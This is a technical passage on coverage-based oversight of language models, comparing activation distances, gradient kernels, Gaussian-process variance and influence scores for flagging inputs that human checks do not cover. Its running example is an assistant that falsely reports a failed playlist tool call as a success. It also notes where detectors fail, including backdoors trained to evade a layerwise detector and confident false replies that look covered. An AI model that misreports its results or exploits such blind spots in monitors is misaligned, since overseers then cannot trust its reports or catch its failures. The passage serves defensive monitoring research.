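*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares each image with the average representation of each class and uses the highest cosine similarity as the score. With a standard 100-class image collection as the reference, this method had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.876 for nearest neighbours and 0.827 for plain Mahalanobis distance. Nearest neighbours did slightly better with a similar ten-class collection. Müller and Hein, however, found that their normalised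 Mahalanobis distance outperformed cosine methods. The ranking seems to depend on the network and the data, so none of these measures is a safe default.

The local outlier factor compares the density around a new input with the density around its neighbours. Let *N*(*a*) be the *k* nearest checked cases to *a*, and let *rₖ*(*b*) be the distance from a checked case *b* to its own *k*-th neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

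reach(*a*, *b*) = max(*rₖ*(*b*), ‖*a* − *b*‖)

density(*a*) = 1 / (average of reach(*a*, *b*) over *N*(*a*))

LOF(*a*) = (average of density(*b*) over *N*(*a*)) / density(*a*)

A factor near 1 means the input's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a much larger factor means the input is isolated. Suppose one group of checked cases lies at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and another at 10, 12 and 14. With *k* = 1, a new input at −0.5 has a factor of 5, because it is 0.5 from its nearest checked case in a group with gaps of 0.1. An input at 16 is 2 from its nearest checked case but has a factor of 1, because the gaps in that group are also 2.

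This adjustment is useful when some kinds of text naturally vary more than others. But wide gaps between reviewed examples may also mean that reviewers have checked very little text of that kind. The local outlier factor would treat this thin coverage as normal, so an overseer should use it only alongside the plain nearest-neighbour distance.

### Looking up neighbours at every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbours, an older method for classifiers, also uses the neighbours' labels. As Papernot and Frosst describe it in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, the method finds the *k* nearest training examples at each layer and counts how many have a different label from a proposed answer. The answer's credibility is the share of a separate set of labelled examples that have higher counts than the new input.

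The method could use reviewers' verdicts in place of labels. Suppose it finds a new case's five nearest neighbours at each of four layers, and six of the 20 are responses that reviewers rejected. If 4 of 100 separate approved cases have more than six rejected neighbours, the credibility of treating the new case as acceptable is 0.04. A reviewer could also read the neighbours to see why the score is low. But the neighbours may agree even when they are all far from the new case, so the score does not replace a measure of distance.

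In Papernot and Frosst's examples, a network trained on handwritten digits was often confident when given printed letters, but its answers had low credibility. The method also gave low credibility to most road-sign images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the method can try to change an image so that its early activations resemble those of the wrong class. Many images altered this way were ambiguous even to people. This result is less reassuring for text, because an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways.

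### Feature collapse

Distance can reflect only the differences between inputs that the representation preserves. If a layer adds two numbers together, the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both produce 4, so the distance between them is zero under any measure. Feature collapse occurs when a model gives the same or nearly the same representation to inputs that people would distinguish. A new input can then appear to be covered by earlier checks even though nobody has examined anything like it.

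Sometimes the model itself maps different conversations to the same internal representation. If two conversations have identical activations for every token at some layer, all later computation is the same, and so is the probability of each reply.

In other cases the summary loses a difference that the model still uses. "Delete the draft and keep the contract" has the same words as "Delete the contract and keep the draft", so averaging very early activations may make the two requests look almost identical, even though the model can follow each one correctly. Storing the activations of individual tokens solves this problem, but it cannot restore a difference that the model itself has lost.

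Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model to find out why adding Mahalanobis distance helped more with some failures than with others. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic replies lay along the same line, possibly because of collapse, while insecure code lay far from it. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% for insecure code and from 55.7% to 62.2% for sycophancy. The relative improvement was larger for insecure code only because the guard alone had caught none of it. Even when a type of failure lies far from the line on average, a strict threshold can still miss most individual cases.

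Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the representations of many unfamiliar inputs concentrated near one point. Before training, the networks placed all inputs close together. Training moved the representations of the training data and similar inputs away from that starting point, but moved those of dissimilar inputs much less.

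If the same thing happens in a language model, checking one strange input could make many unrelated strange inputs look covered. A reviewer might approve a harmless string of random characters, and that string might then be the nearest neighbour of a new kind of attack. This is another reason to keep gibberish out of the checked set.

Around 2020 researchers tried to prevent collapse by changing how they trained networks. They wanted the distance between two representations to stay within fixed limits of the distance between the inputs *x* and *x*′:

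*L*₁‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*₂‖*x* − *x*′‖

Here *h*(*x*) is the representation of *x*. The lower limit keeps different inputs from getting nearly the same representation, and the upper limit keeps small changes to an input from causing large changes in its representation. Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can change distances and adds a final layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) penalises a network for being too sensitive or too insensitive to its input, and classifies by distance from learned class centres.

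These methods have limits even when a developer can train the network from the start. If each layer can shrink a distance by half, two inputs that start 1 apart could be about 0.001 apart after ten layers. The methods also preserve distances between raw inputs, such as images compared pixel by pixel, and those distances are often a poor measure of whether two inputs have the same correct response.

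A developer with a finished language model cannot add these constraints without retraining it. It is easier to measure distance at several layers and to keep some tokens separate. The developer can also write pairs of cases that need opposite replies, such as the success and error versions of the playlist call. A layer that places the two cases in a pair closer together than two harmless rewordings of the same request is a poor choice for judging coverage of tool calls.

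Another option is to train a copy of the model to distinguish such cases, then measure distance in the copy. In Ren and colleagues' experiments with an image model, further training on the reference classes raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.67 to 0.94. But the extra training emphasises the labelled distinctions, so it may not help with a difference that nobody thought to label. Distances in the copy also don't directly show how the original model handles the inputs.

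### Changes between layers

Some recent detectors look at how a representation changes from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues' method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, takes the activations *h* of the prompt's last token and subtracts each layer from the next:

*δₗ* = *hₗ*₊₁ − *hₗ*

It then compares every number in *δₗ* with its mean *μₗ* and standard deviation *σₗ* on a set of ordinary examples:

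*sₗ* = ‖(*δₗ* − *μₗ*) / *σₗ*‖

If a number normally changes by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 0.5 contributes 3 standard deviations. The method puts the scores from all layers on a common scale and combines them in a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. The matrix for this second step has only one row per layer, so 200 reference examples were enough, and people could realistically check that many.

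Min and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On two of them, it missed fewer than 1% of inputs with a backdoor trigger on average. It missed 1.3% on the third and 4.2% on the fourth, after they excluded one backdoored version of each because it misbehaved even on ordinary inputs. Including those versions raises the figures to 6.8% and 9.4%. The method also flagged 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks and every plain-text prompt injection.

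These rates look far better than those of Feng and colleagues, but the thresholds were much looser. In the backdoor tests, the average false positive rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model. At those rates, a service with a million acceptable conversations a day would have at least 125,000 false alarms daily. The attacks were also well-known types that deliberately redirect the model, whereas an honest mistake may cause no unusual change between layers.

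The method checks only the prompt, so it could detect an unusual tool error but not the assistant's false claim of success. Its reference examples must also match the intended use, since a general set of instructions did not work for email or questions about code. An attacker who could train the backdoor to avoid detection had some success, and in the worst of these tests the method missed 76.5% of triggered inputs.

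Distances computed from how representations change between layers can also be misleading. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found that a tightly clustered group of toxic texts can score as closer to the reference than ordinary texts do, even when the group's centre is farther away.

### Separate distances for each token

A detector can also compute a distance for every token and use the largest. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, did this with two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Each model plans a fixed number of actions and represents each planned action as a token. For each position *s* in the plan, the researchers computed a mean *μₛ* and covariance Σ*ₛ* from the data used for the model's final training. The score is

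max over *s* of (*zₛ* − *μₛ*)ᵀ (Σ*ₛ* + *λI*)⁻¹ (*zₛ* − *μₛ*)

Here *λI* adds a small constant to each variance. A single unusual action is enough to raise the score. On a task with a drawer, using the same mean and covariance for every position made detection worse, raising a combined measure of accuracy and the time to raise an alarm from 0.19 to 0.24 (lower is better).

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-world tasks and in simulation. It often raised an alarm early, and it was good at noticing robots that repeated a failed movement. A second detector, which checked whether successive plans agreed, was better at catching jerky movements. Neither was reliable on every task, but the two together were more dependable than either alone. They can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because its activations and plans may both look normal. The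 playlist assistant's cheerful false report is a similar failure.

Chat conversations do not have fixed positions in this sense. The 40th token may be part of the user's request in one conversation and part of an error message in another. A developer could instead compute separate averages for user messages, tool results and replies. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so long conversations need a correction.

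*TrajGuard* computes distances while the model writes its reply. At eight selected layers, it compares each new token with benign and malicious reference examples. This could reveal a problem not visible in the prompt, but the malicious examples have to come from known failures.

### Storage and running costs

Storage costs depend mainly on how many tokens and layers the developer keeps. Suppose each token has 4,096 activations per layer, and each activation takes two bytes. For 10,000 checked conversations of 2,000 tokens each, the storage needed is:

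| What the developer stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 82 MB |
| Last token, 32 layers | 2.6 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 164 GB |
| Every token, 32 layers | 5.2 TB |

A Mahalanobis detector works without storing individual cases. At four bytes per number, a full covariance matrix takes 67 MB per layer, while the means and variances alone take about 33 KB. But storing the cases lets reviewers look up an input's neighbours and remove a mistaken approval without running the whole set again. Storing the last token's representation at every layer is a reasonable compromise.

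Measuring the distance takes little computation compared with running the model. Comparing one vector with 10,000 others takes about 41 million multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. Min and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 0.1%. Seligmann and colleagues' combined detector added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, an increase of 1.3% to 2.2%.

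Preparing the reference set takes longer. In one robot task, Seligmann and colleagues needed 60 to 67 minutes to extract the activations and another 3 minutes to compute the statistics. A developer must repeat this for every new version of the model because activations from different versions are not directly comparable. All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which companies usually do not have if they use the model only through an online service.

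## Similarity from gradients: kernels

Activation distance counts every difference within a layer, even if it doesn't affect the output, whereas gradient kernels weight each difference by its effect on the output.

### How a training step on one case affects another

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, derived a kernel of this kind. Let *f*(*x*) be a single number the model outputs for input *x*, such as the probability of a certain reply, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be its gradient. To raise *f*(*x*) by a small amount *ε*, change the parameters by

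*δ* = *ε* ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²

A small parameter change moves any output by roughly the inner product of that change and the output's gradient. The output at another input *x*′ therefore moves by about

*ε* (∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²

In the model with one parameter *w* that outputs *w* times *x*, raising the output at *x* = 3 by 0.03 means raising *w* by 0.01, which raises the output at *x* = 2 by 0.02. The formula gives the same result: 0.03 × (3 × 2) / 9 = 0.02.

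The relative effect depends on where the step starts. Here the output at 2 moves two-thirds as far as the output at 3, but a step aimed at 2 moves the output at 3 one and a half times as far. Charpiat and colleagues therefore also give two symmetric versions. The plain inner product is the neural tangent kernel:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a score between −1 and 1:

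*k*ₙ(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′) / (‖∇*f*(*x*)‖ ‖∇*f*(*x*′)‖)

The gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / 25 = 0.96, so a step on one case has almost its full effect on the other. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0, so a small step on one does not change the other. A negative score means raising one output lowers the other.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, comparing every pair of outputs would produce 10 billion values for each pair of inputs, so a developer has to reduce the model's response to one number. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses the average probability of the tokens in the response. Computing the gradient of this average takes only one backward pass.

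### Whether a lesson carries over

Suppose a developer trains the assistant slightly towards admitting that the playlist call failed, and wants to know whether it will now also admit that a calendar booking failed. The kernel predicts how much the correction will carry over to the calendar case, at least for a small training step. Activation distance shows only that the two conversations look alike at some layer.

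The two measures are related. In a network that uses each weight only once, every entry in the gradient is an activation multiplied by the effect on the output of the neuron that receives it. Charpiat and colleagues show that the kernel is then a weighted sum over all the activations *aᵢ* in the network:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ*ᵢ* *λᵢ*(*x*, *x*′) *aᵢ*(*x*) *aᵢ*(*x*′)

The weight *λᵢ* is zero if the activation has no effect on the output, and the developer does not have to choose a layer. If two inputs have the same gradient in such a network, they also have the same output and the same values for every activation that affects the output. Any difference between inputs that the model still uses therefore appears in the gradient, although it can be missing from a single layer.

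This guarantee is weaker for language models because they reuse their weights at every token. The kernel therefore compares sums over tokens, in which differences between individual tokens can cancel out. As with activation distance, a high similarity does not mean the shared behaviour is right.

Charpiat and colleagues tried the kernel on a network that aligns building maps with aerial photographs. For a photograph of a planned residential area, the kernel found similar neighbourhoods, while a standard activation distance returned images with no obvious connection to it. They compared examples by eye and did not report a retrieval score. The activation distance sometimes worked reasonably well, and the kernel sometimes matched images that a person would not consider alike.

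The kernel also helps explain why the representations of unfamiliar inputs can cluster together. Huang and colleagues show that how fast training moves an input's representation depends on the inner products between its gradient and the gradients of the training examples.

### One coverage score for the whole checked set

A reviewer needs one number for each input that summarises its similarity to thousands of checked cases. The simplest option is to add the similarities up. Charpiat and colleagues do this efficiently by storing only the sum of the normalised gradients. However, this method would count ten near-copies of one checked case ten times.

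A Gaussian process deals with such duplicates. It treats an unknown quantity, here the quality of the model's response, as random, and uses the kernel to specify how closely its values at two inputs are related. Checking some inputs reduces the uncertainty about others. The variance that remains at *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*, *C*) (*K* + *N*)⁻¹ *k*(*C*, *x*)

Here *C* is the checked set, *k*(*x*, *C*) lists the similarities between *x* and each checked case, and *k*(*C*, *x*) is the same list written as a column. *K* is the matrix of similarities between the checked cases. The diagonal of *N* has a noise term for each check, and a larger term means a less reliable check. The first part of the formula is the uncertainty before any checks, and the second is the amount the checks remove.

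With a single check at similarity *s* and noise *n*, and with *k*(*x*, *x*) = 1, the formula becomes *v* = 1 − *s*² / (1 + *n*). The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real model:

| Checks | Noise per check | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| One at similarity 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| One at similarity 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Two unrelated cases at similarity 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
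| Two duplicates at similarity 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| One at similarity 0.9, poorly reviewed | 1 | 0.60 |

One check at similarity 0.6 leaves 0.67, so the duplicate removes only another 0.01 or so. A thousand duplicates would still leave 0.64.

A hurried review should count for less because its noise term is larger. If ten reviewers judge the case at similarity 0.9, each with a noise of 1 and independent errors, *v* falls to 0.26, the same as after one careful review. If they all make the same mistake, their errors are not independent, and *N* needs off-diagonal entries to represent this. In the extreme case, the ten reviews count as one and *v* falls only to 0.60. The formula doesn't specify how to convert a reviewer's miss rate into a noise value, so the developer has to set that scale by experiment.

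No verdict appears anywhere in the formula. It needs only a record of which cases people checked and how reliably. A developer can therefore calculate how much a planned check would help before anyone does it. But *v* is also low next to a case that reviewers rejected. A companion formula estimates the quality itself from the list of verdicts *y*:

*m*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *C*) (*K* + *N*)⁻¹ *y*

If 1 means acceptable and −1 means unacceptable, a single rejected case at similarity 0.9 gives an estimate of −0.82, and a single approved case at the same similarity gives 0.82. The value of *v* is 0.26 in both situations.

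### Where the variance can mislead

*AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) shows that when every check has the same noise, this variance is a form of squared Mahalanobis distance applied to gradients. As the noise approaches zero, *v* becomes the squared distance from the new gradient to the nearest combination of reference gradients.

*v* can be low for a conversation that combines features evaluators have only checked separately. Suppose they have checked one case with gradient (1, 0), in which a tool failed and the assistant said so, and another with gradient (0, 1), in which a tool worked and the assistant reported success. A new conversation with the same fault as the playlist conversation, a tool failure reported as a success, might have the gradient (0.707, 0.707). Its similarity to each checked case is only about 0.71, but its *v* is 0.09, lower than any value in the table, even though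 nobody has checked that combination. Real gradients have far more directions, so this may happen less often, but it is a good reason to record the highest single similarity alongside *v*.

Confident replies can also look safe before anyone has checked them. When *f* is a probability *p* produced by the usual S-shaped function, its gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 when *p* = 0.999. The variance scales with the square of the gradient, so other things being equal, the confident reply starts with a variance about 60,000 times smaller. The assistant's cheerful false report could look safe for this reason alone. The normalised kernel cancels the factor and gives every input a starting variance of 1.

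### Approximations for large models

A model with 8 billion parameters has a gradient of 8 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, storing the gradients takes 16 GB for one case and 160 TB for 10,000 checked cases. The matrix *K* takes only about 400 MB. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as running the model on the same text.

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to use only the gradient for the last layer, which needs no backward pass through the rest of the network. Nguyen and colleagues showed that, for an output that measures how far a classifier's prediction is from a uniform distribution, the normalised kernel is then the cosine similarity of the last-layer activations multiplied by a term that compares the predicted probabilities. This shortcut therefore loses most of what distinguishes gradients from activations.

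Random projection keeps information from every layer. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list, and inner products between the short lists approximate the originals. With 2,048 numbers per case, 10,000 cases take about 82 MB. Ananth and Yue prove that the length required depends on the effective dimension of the gradients and not on the number of parameters:

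*d* = Σ*ⱼ* *sⱼ*² / (*sⱼ*² + *λ*)

Here *sⱼ*² measures how strongly the reference gradients vary in direction *j*, and *λ* is the noise. If *sⱼ*² is 9, 1 and 0.01 in three directions and *λ* = 1, the sum is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.01, or about 1.4 effective dimensions instead of three. In experiments with models of molecules, increasing the size of the projected gradient from 128 to 2,048 numbers brought no consistent improvement. A full random projection matrix for 8 billion parameters and 2,048 outputs has about 16 trillion entries, so a developer has to generate it in pieces or use a matrix with a simpler structure.

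Laplace methods estimate which other parameter values would fit the training data about as well as the trained ones. They do this by fitting a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values, which amounts to weighting the gradients by the curvature of the training loss. The full curvature matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters, so practical versions keep only its diagonal, build each layer's part from two smaller matrices (the Kronecker-factored version), or cover only the last layer.

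Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, compared several of these. They used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how well each method detected photographs of house numbers. These were the results for their largest network:

| Method | AUROC | Preparation | Testing |
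|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.924 | none | 0.9 s |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.923 | 41 s | 1.1 s |
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 0.917 | 71 s | 4.1 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.934 | 5,550 s | 1.2 s |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.944 | 14,600 s | 2,840 s |
| Variational Laplace | 0.960 | 26,300 s | 364 s |
| Gaussian process on activations | 0.953 | 10 s | 3.3 s |

Variational Laplace, which approximates a Gaussian process with a tangent kernel, had the highest score. Bergna and colleagues' own method, in the last row, came close with a tiny fraction of the computation. It applies the same variance formula to activations, with an ordinary kernel that falls as distance grows. A developer should therefore try the formula on activations first and use gradients only if they reveal failures that activations miss.

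Bergna and colleagues used last-layer Laplace on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, to distinguish Wikipedia articles from other web text. The method did no better than chance, and its curvature estimate had shrunk almost to zero.

Low-rank methods calculate over only a few directions, often the small matrices that developers add to a model when they fine-tune it. This makes Laplace and similar methods practical for language models but leaves out everything outside those directions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested such methods on models fine-tuned with school science questions. On university chemistry and physics questions, every method's confidence matched its accuracy less well, and the Laplace version also answered poorly. These estimates may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the main reason an overseer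 would use them.

The calculation can also use only the checked cases nearest to each new input. Bergna and colleagues use 50 neighbours and prove that leaving out reference points can never lower the variance. The shortcut can therefore make an input look less covered than it is, but never more, so its errors can take up reviewers' time but do not hide uncovered inputs.

### Experiments with tangent-kernel uncertainty

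Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate uncertainty without computing the variance formula directly. They replace the trained network with a linear approximation, make several copies with randomly altered parameters, and train each copy until it fits the training data again. Where the copies' outputs still differ, the training data has not determined the answer. For some loss functions, the spread of these outputs matches the Gaussian-process variance with no noise.

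They trained a small image network on handwritten digits and tested whether it could detect pictures of clothing, then swapped the two collections. The comparison was with the unmodified network and with a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from scratch:

| Training images | Method | AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Unmodified network | 0.888 | 257 s |
| Digits | Linearised copies | 0.930 | 106 s |
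| Digits | Deep ensemble | 0.932 | 2,845 s |
| Clothing | Unmodified network | 0.840 | 158 s |
| Clothing | Linearised copies | 0.904 | 89 s |
| Clothing | Deep ensemble | 0.876 | 1,587 s |

To find inputs that the checks do not cover, a developer could use this method but require the copies to agree with the original model only on the checked cases. The checks do not determine the model's behaviour on any input where the copies still disagree. Wilson and colleagues used the training data as their reference set, so they did not try this.

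Ananth and Yue tested the formula on networks that predict the forces between atoms, where chemists can calculate the right answer. On four molecules, the variance had an average rank correlation of 0.68 with the real error. An ensemble of three networks reached 0.64, and a method that needs less compute, randomly switching off parts of one network, reached 0.35.

They then used the variance to choose molecular structures to label and add to the training data, in batches of 50. After each choice they updated the variance of the remaining candidates, which needs no label or retraining. On a collection of chemical reactions, the force error after 1,000 labels was about 1.2 kilocalories per mole per ångström. It was about 3 when they scored the candidates only once per batch, because the choices then overlapped. A full cycle took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. They did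 not compare the method with others designed to choose varied examples.

A developer can use the same update to choose the next 50 conversations for review, but the correlation with error may not carry over to oversight. A network makes larger errors far from its training data because it has learned less there. Checking a conversation does not train the model, so a conversation far from the checked set may be no more likely to contain a failure than one close to it.

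Grünefeld and colleagues came closest to testing a different reference set. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort messages from 20 online discussion groups, then estimated its uncertainty using curvature from only one subject area at a time. They divided each estimate by the corresponding estimate based on all the areas and scaled the results to average 1. With computing messages as the reference, the result was 0.28 for computing and 1.88 for groups that discuss subjects such as politics. With those groups as the reference, it was 0.32 for them and 1.88 for computing.

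The model had trained on every subject, yet the uncertainty depended on the chosen reference set. Grünefeld and colleagues regard this as a bias because they want to know what the model learned from all its data. An overseer wants this dependence, and could use the inputs that people have checked as the reference set. However, the experiment did not test whether high uncertainty exposes failures.

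Their own method drops the reference data and uses only the squared length of the gradient, which is the *k*(*x*, *x*) term of the variance formula. They tested whether it could identify wrong answers from four language models. Its average AUROC was 0.55 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 0.52 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Adding a measure of how evenly the model was split between answers raised these to 0.63 and 0.61. Without reference data, gradient length is a weak sign of error and does not measure coverage.

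### When a network behaves like its linear approximation

All these methods replace the model with a straight-line approximation around its trained parameters *θ*:

*f*(*θ* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*θ*) + ∇*f*(*θ*) · *δ*

Suppose the output is *w*² and training has set *w* to 1, so the gradient is 2. If *w* rises by 0.01, the linear approximation gives an increase of 0.02 in the output, close to the true increase of 0.0201. If *w* rises by 1, the approximation gives 2, but the true increase is 3. Charpiat and colleagues' similarity measure relies on the approximation only for a tiny step, whereas reading the Gaussian-process variance as uncertainty about the model requires it to hold across all the parameter values that remain plausible.

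The approximation has its strongest theoretical support for infinitely wide networks, which no real model is. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites a proof that it holds throughout training if such networks start from random parameters and use a squared-error loss. Wilson and colleagues note that in networks of realistic width, the kernel changes as the network learns. A kernel computed before or early in training therefore poorly describes the finished model.

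Fine-tuning is a more favourable case, because the parameters usually move much less. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable for sufficiently wide pretrained networks with the transformer design of current language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. But *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) points out that earlier results on fine-tuning with prompts require specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. Long reinforcement learning runs that teach a model new skills are less likely to meet such conditions than brief corrective fine-tuning.

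Grünefeld and colleagues checked the approximation on networks small enough to sample plausible parameter values directly. In one curve-fitting problem, an estimate that combined the linear approximation with curvature from the data had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the sampled uncertainty. Gradient length alone reached 0.81, so most of its error came from ignoring the data. But when a network had to separate points arranged in two rings, the correlations were only 0.46 for the combined estimate and 0.44 for gradient length alone. This small difference suggests that the linear approximation itself was failing.

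A developer can test the kernel's predictions on a copy of the model under oversight. The developer trains the copy for one small step on a single checked case, measures how its outputs change on a few hundred other cases, and compares those changes with the predictions. The developer can then repeat the test with larger steps until the predictions fail. If they fail at step sizes smaller than a typical correction needs, the kernel cannot predict which other cases that correction will fix.

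Even an accurate prediction of probabilities can miss a change in behaviour. Suppose the assistant always picks its most likely reply, and the only alternative to a false "ready" is an honest error report. If the probability of the false "ready" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the kernel would register a change of only 0.02, but the user would see the error report instead of "ready".

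## Influence scores: can any checked case explain this output?

A tangent kernel predicts the effect of one small training step on a single case. It does not account for the model's other training examples, and the same step could worsen performance on some of them. Influence scores correct for this by giving less weight to parameter changes that would harm performance on those examples.

### The classical formula

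Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from statistics to ask how a model's loss on a test case *t* would change if one training example *z* counted for slightly more. Their answer is

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The rightmost term, ∇*L*(*z*), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and training on that example moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian *H* measures the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ shrinks this movement in steep directions, where the other examples offer the most "resistance", as Koh and Liang put it. ∇*L*(*t*) converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on the test case. A negative score means that giving *z* more weight would lower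 that loss.

Suppose a model has a single parameter *θ*, fitted to 100 numbers *z* with the loss ½(*θ* − *z*)². The total loss is lowest when *θ* is their average, say 5, and the curvature is 1. One of the numbers is 8, so its gradient is 5 − 8 = −3. A test number of 6 has a gradient of −1, so the influence of the 8 on the test loss is −(−1) × 1 × (−3) = −3. Removing the 8 changes its weight by −1/100, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 0.03. The true rise is 0.031.

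Without *H*⁻¹, the formula is an inner product of two gradients, so it is closely related to the tangent kernel. Koh and Liang show what this curvature term adds, using a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made it harder for the classifier to recognise a particular 7, but without *H*⁻¹ the formula scored all of them as helpful.

A developer can also use the formula to calculate the influence of a checked case that the model never trained on, by asking what would happen if training gave that case a small weight.

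### The normal reason for an output

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking whether a model produced an output for the usual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what a vault's cameras will show. In the trusted examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A robber could swap it for a fake, and the cameras would show the same picture. Christiano's plan is to explain how the model makes its predictions in the trusted cases, then test whether that explanation holds for a new input. If the explanation doesn't hold, the case is a mechanistic anomaly, even if the input and output both look ordinary.

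Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, even if the model processes them in the usual way. For example, an assistant might handle a playlist request in Swahili with the same learned behaviour as one in English. A detector of mechanistic anomalies should not flag the Swahili request, so reviewers would have fewer harmless inputs to check than with other detectors.

Good behaviour can also have a new reason. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a robber is an abnormal reason for the diamond to stay on camera. ARC concedes that its approach might flag such a defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. An assistant that responded to a new tool error by finding another way to create the playlist could raise the same false alarm.

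ARC also had no adequate definition of an explanation. It suggested backdoors as a test problem, because researchers who plant a backdoor know which outputs have an abnormal cause. The research group EleutherAI later tried several detectors based on a model's mechanisms, but its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that none consistently beat methods that use only activations.

### Comparing losses under small parameter changes

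*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence in place of an explanation. The method starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and tests whether any of them can account for the model's answer to a new input. The trusted set serves as a checked set, and the method does not need the training data.

Inverting the Hessian of a large model is impractical, so they use an alternative from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. This method samples many parameter settings *w* near the trained ones and measures how the losses on two cases vary together:

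BIF(*i*, *j*) = −Cov(*ℓᵢ*(*w*), *ℓⱼ*(*w*))

If the parameter changes that raise the loss on one case also raise it on the other, then training on one should help with both. Keenan and colleagues apply this in six steps:

1. Split the trusted cases into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own answer to every reference case and every new input. These answers serve as the labels, so nobody has to know the right ones.
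3. Change the parameters slightly, using random noise and the gradients of a few cases from the sampling set.
4. Record the loss on every reference case and new input, which measures how unlikely the altered model finds the original answer. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Correlate the new input's list of losses with the list for each reference case.
6. Average these correlations and flag the new input if the average is low.

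Each parameter change in step 3 follows the rule

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (*ε*/2)(*nβg*ₜ/*m* + *γ*(*w*ₜ − *w*₀)) + √*ε* *η*ₜ

Here *w*₀ is the trained parameters, *g*ₜ is the gradient summed over *m* of the *n* sampling cases, *ε* is the step size, and *η*ₜ is random noise. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its behaviour on the sampling cases, and a larger *γ* keeps the parameters closer to their trained values.

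Suppose a reference case has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four changes. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the reference case, because their losses rise and fall together. A second input with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, so the reference case doesn't help explain the model's answer to it.

Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more, which can inflate the covariance. They also test the concordance correlation, which falls when two lists differ in average or spread. The first new input above has a concordance of 0.4 with the reference case because its losses are twice as large.

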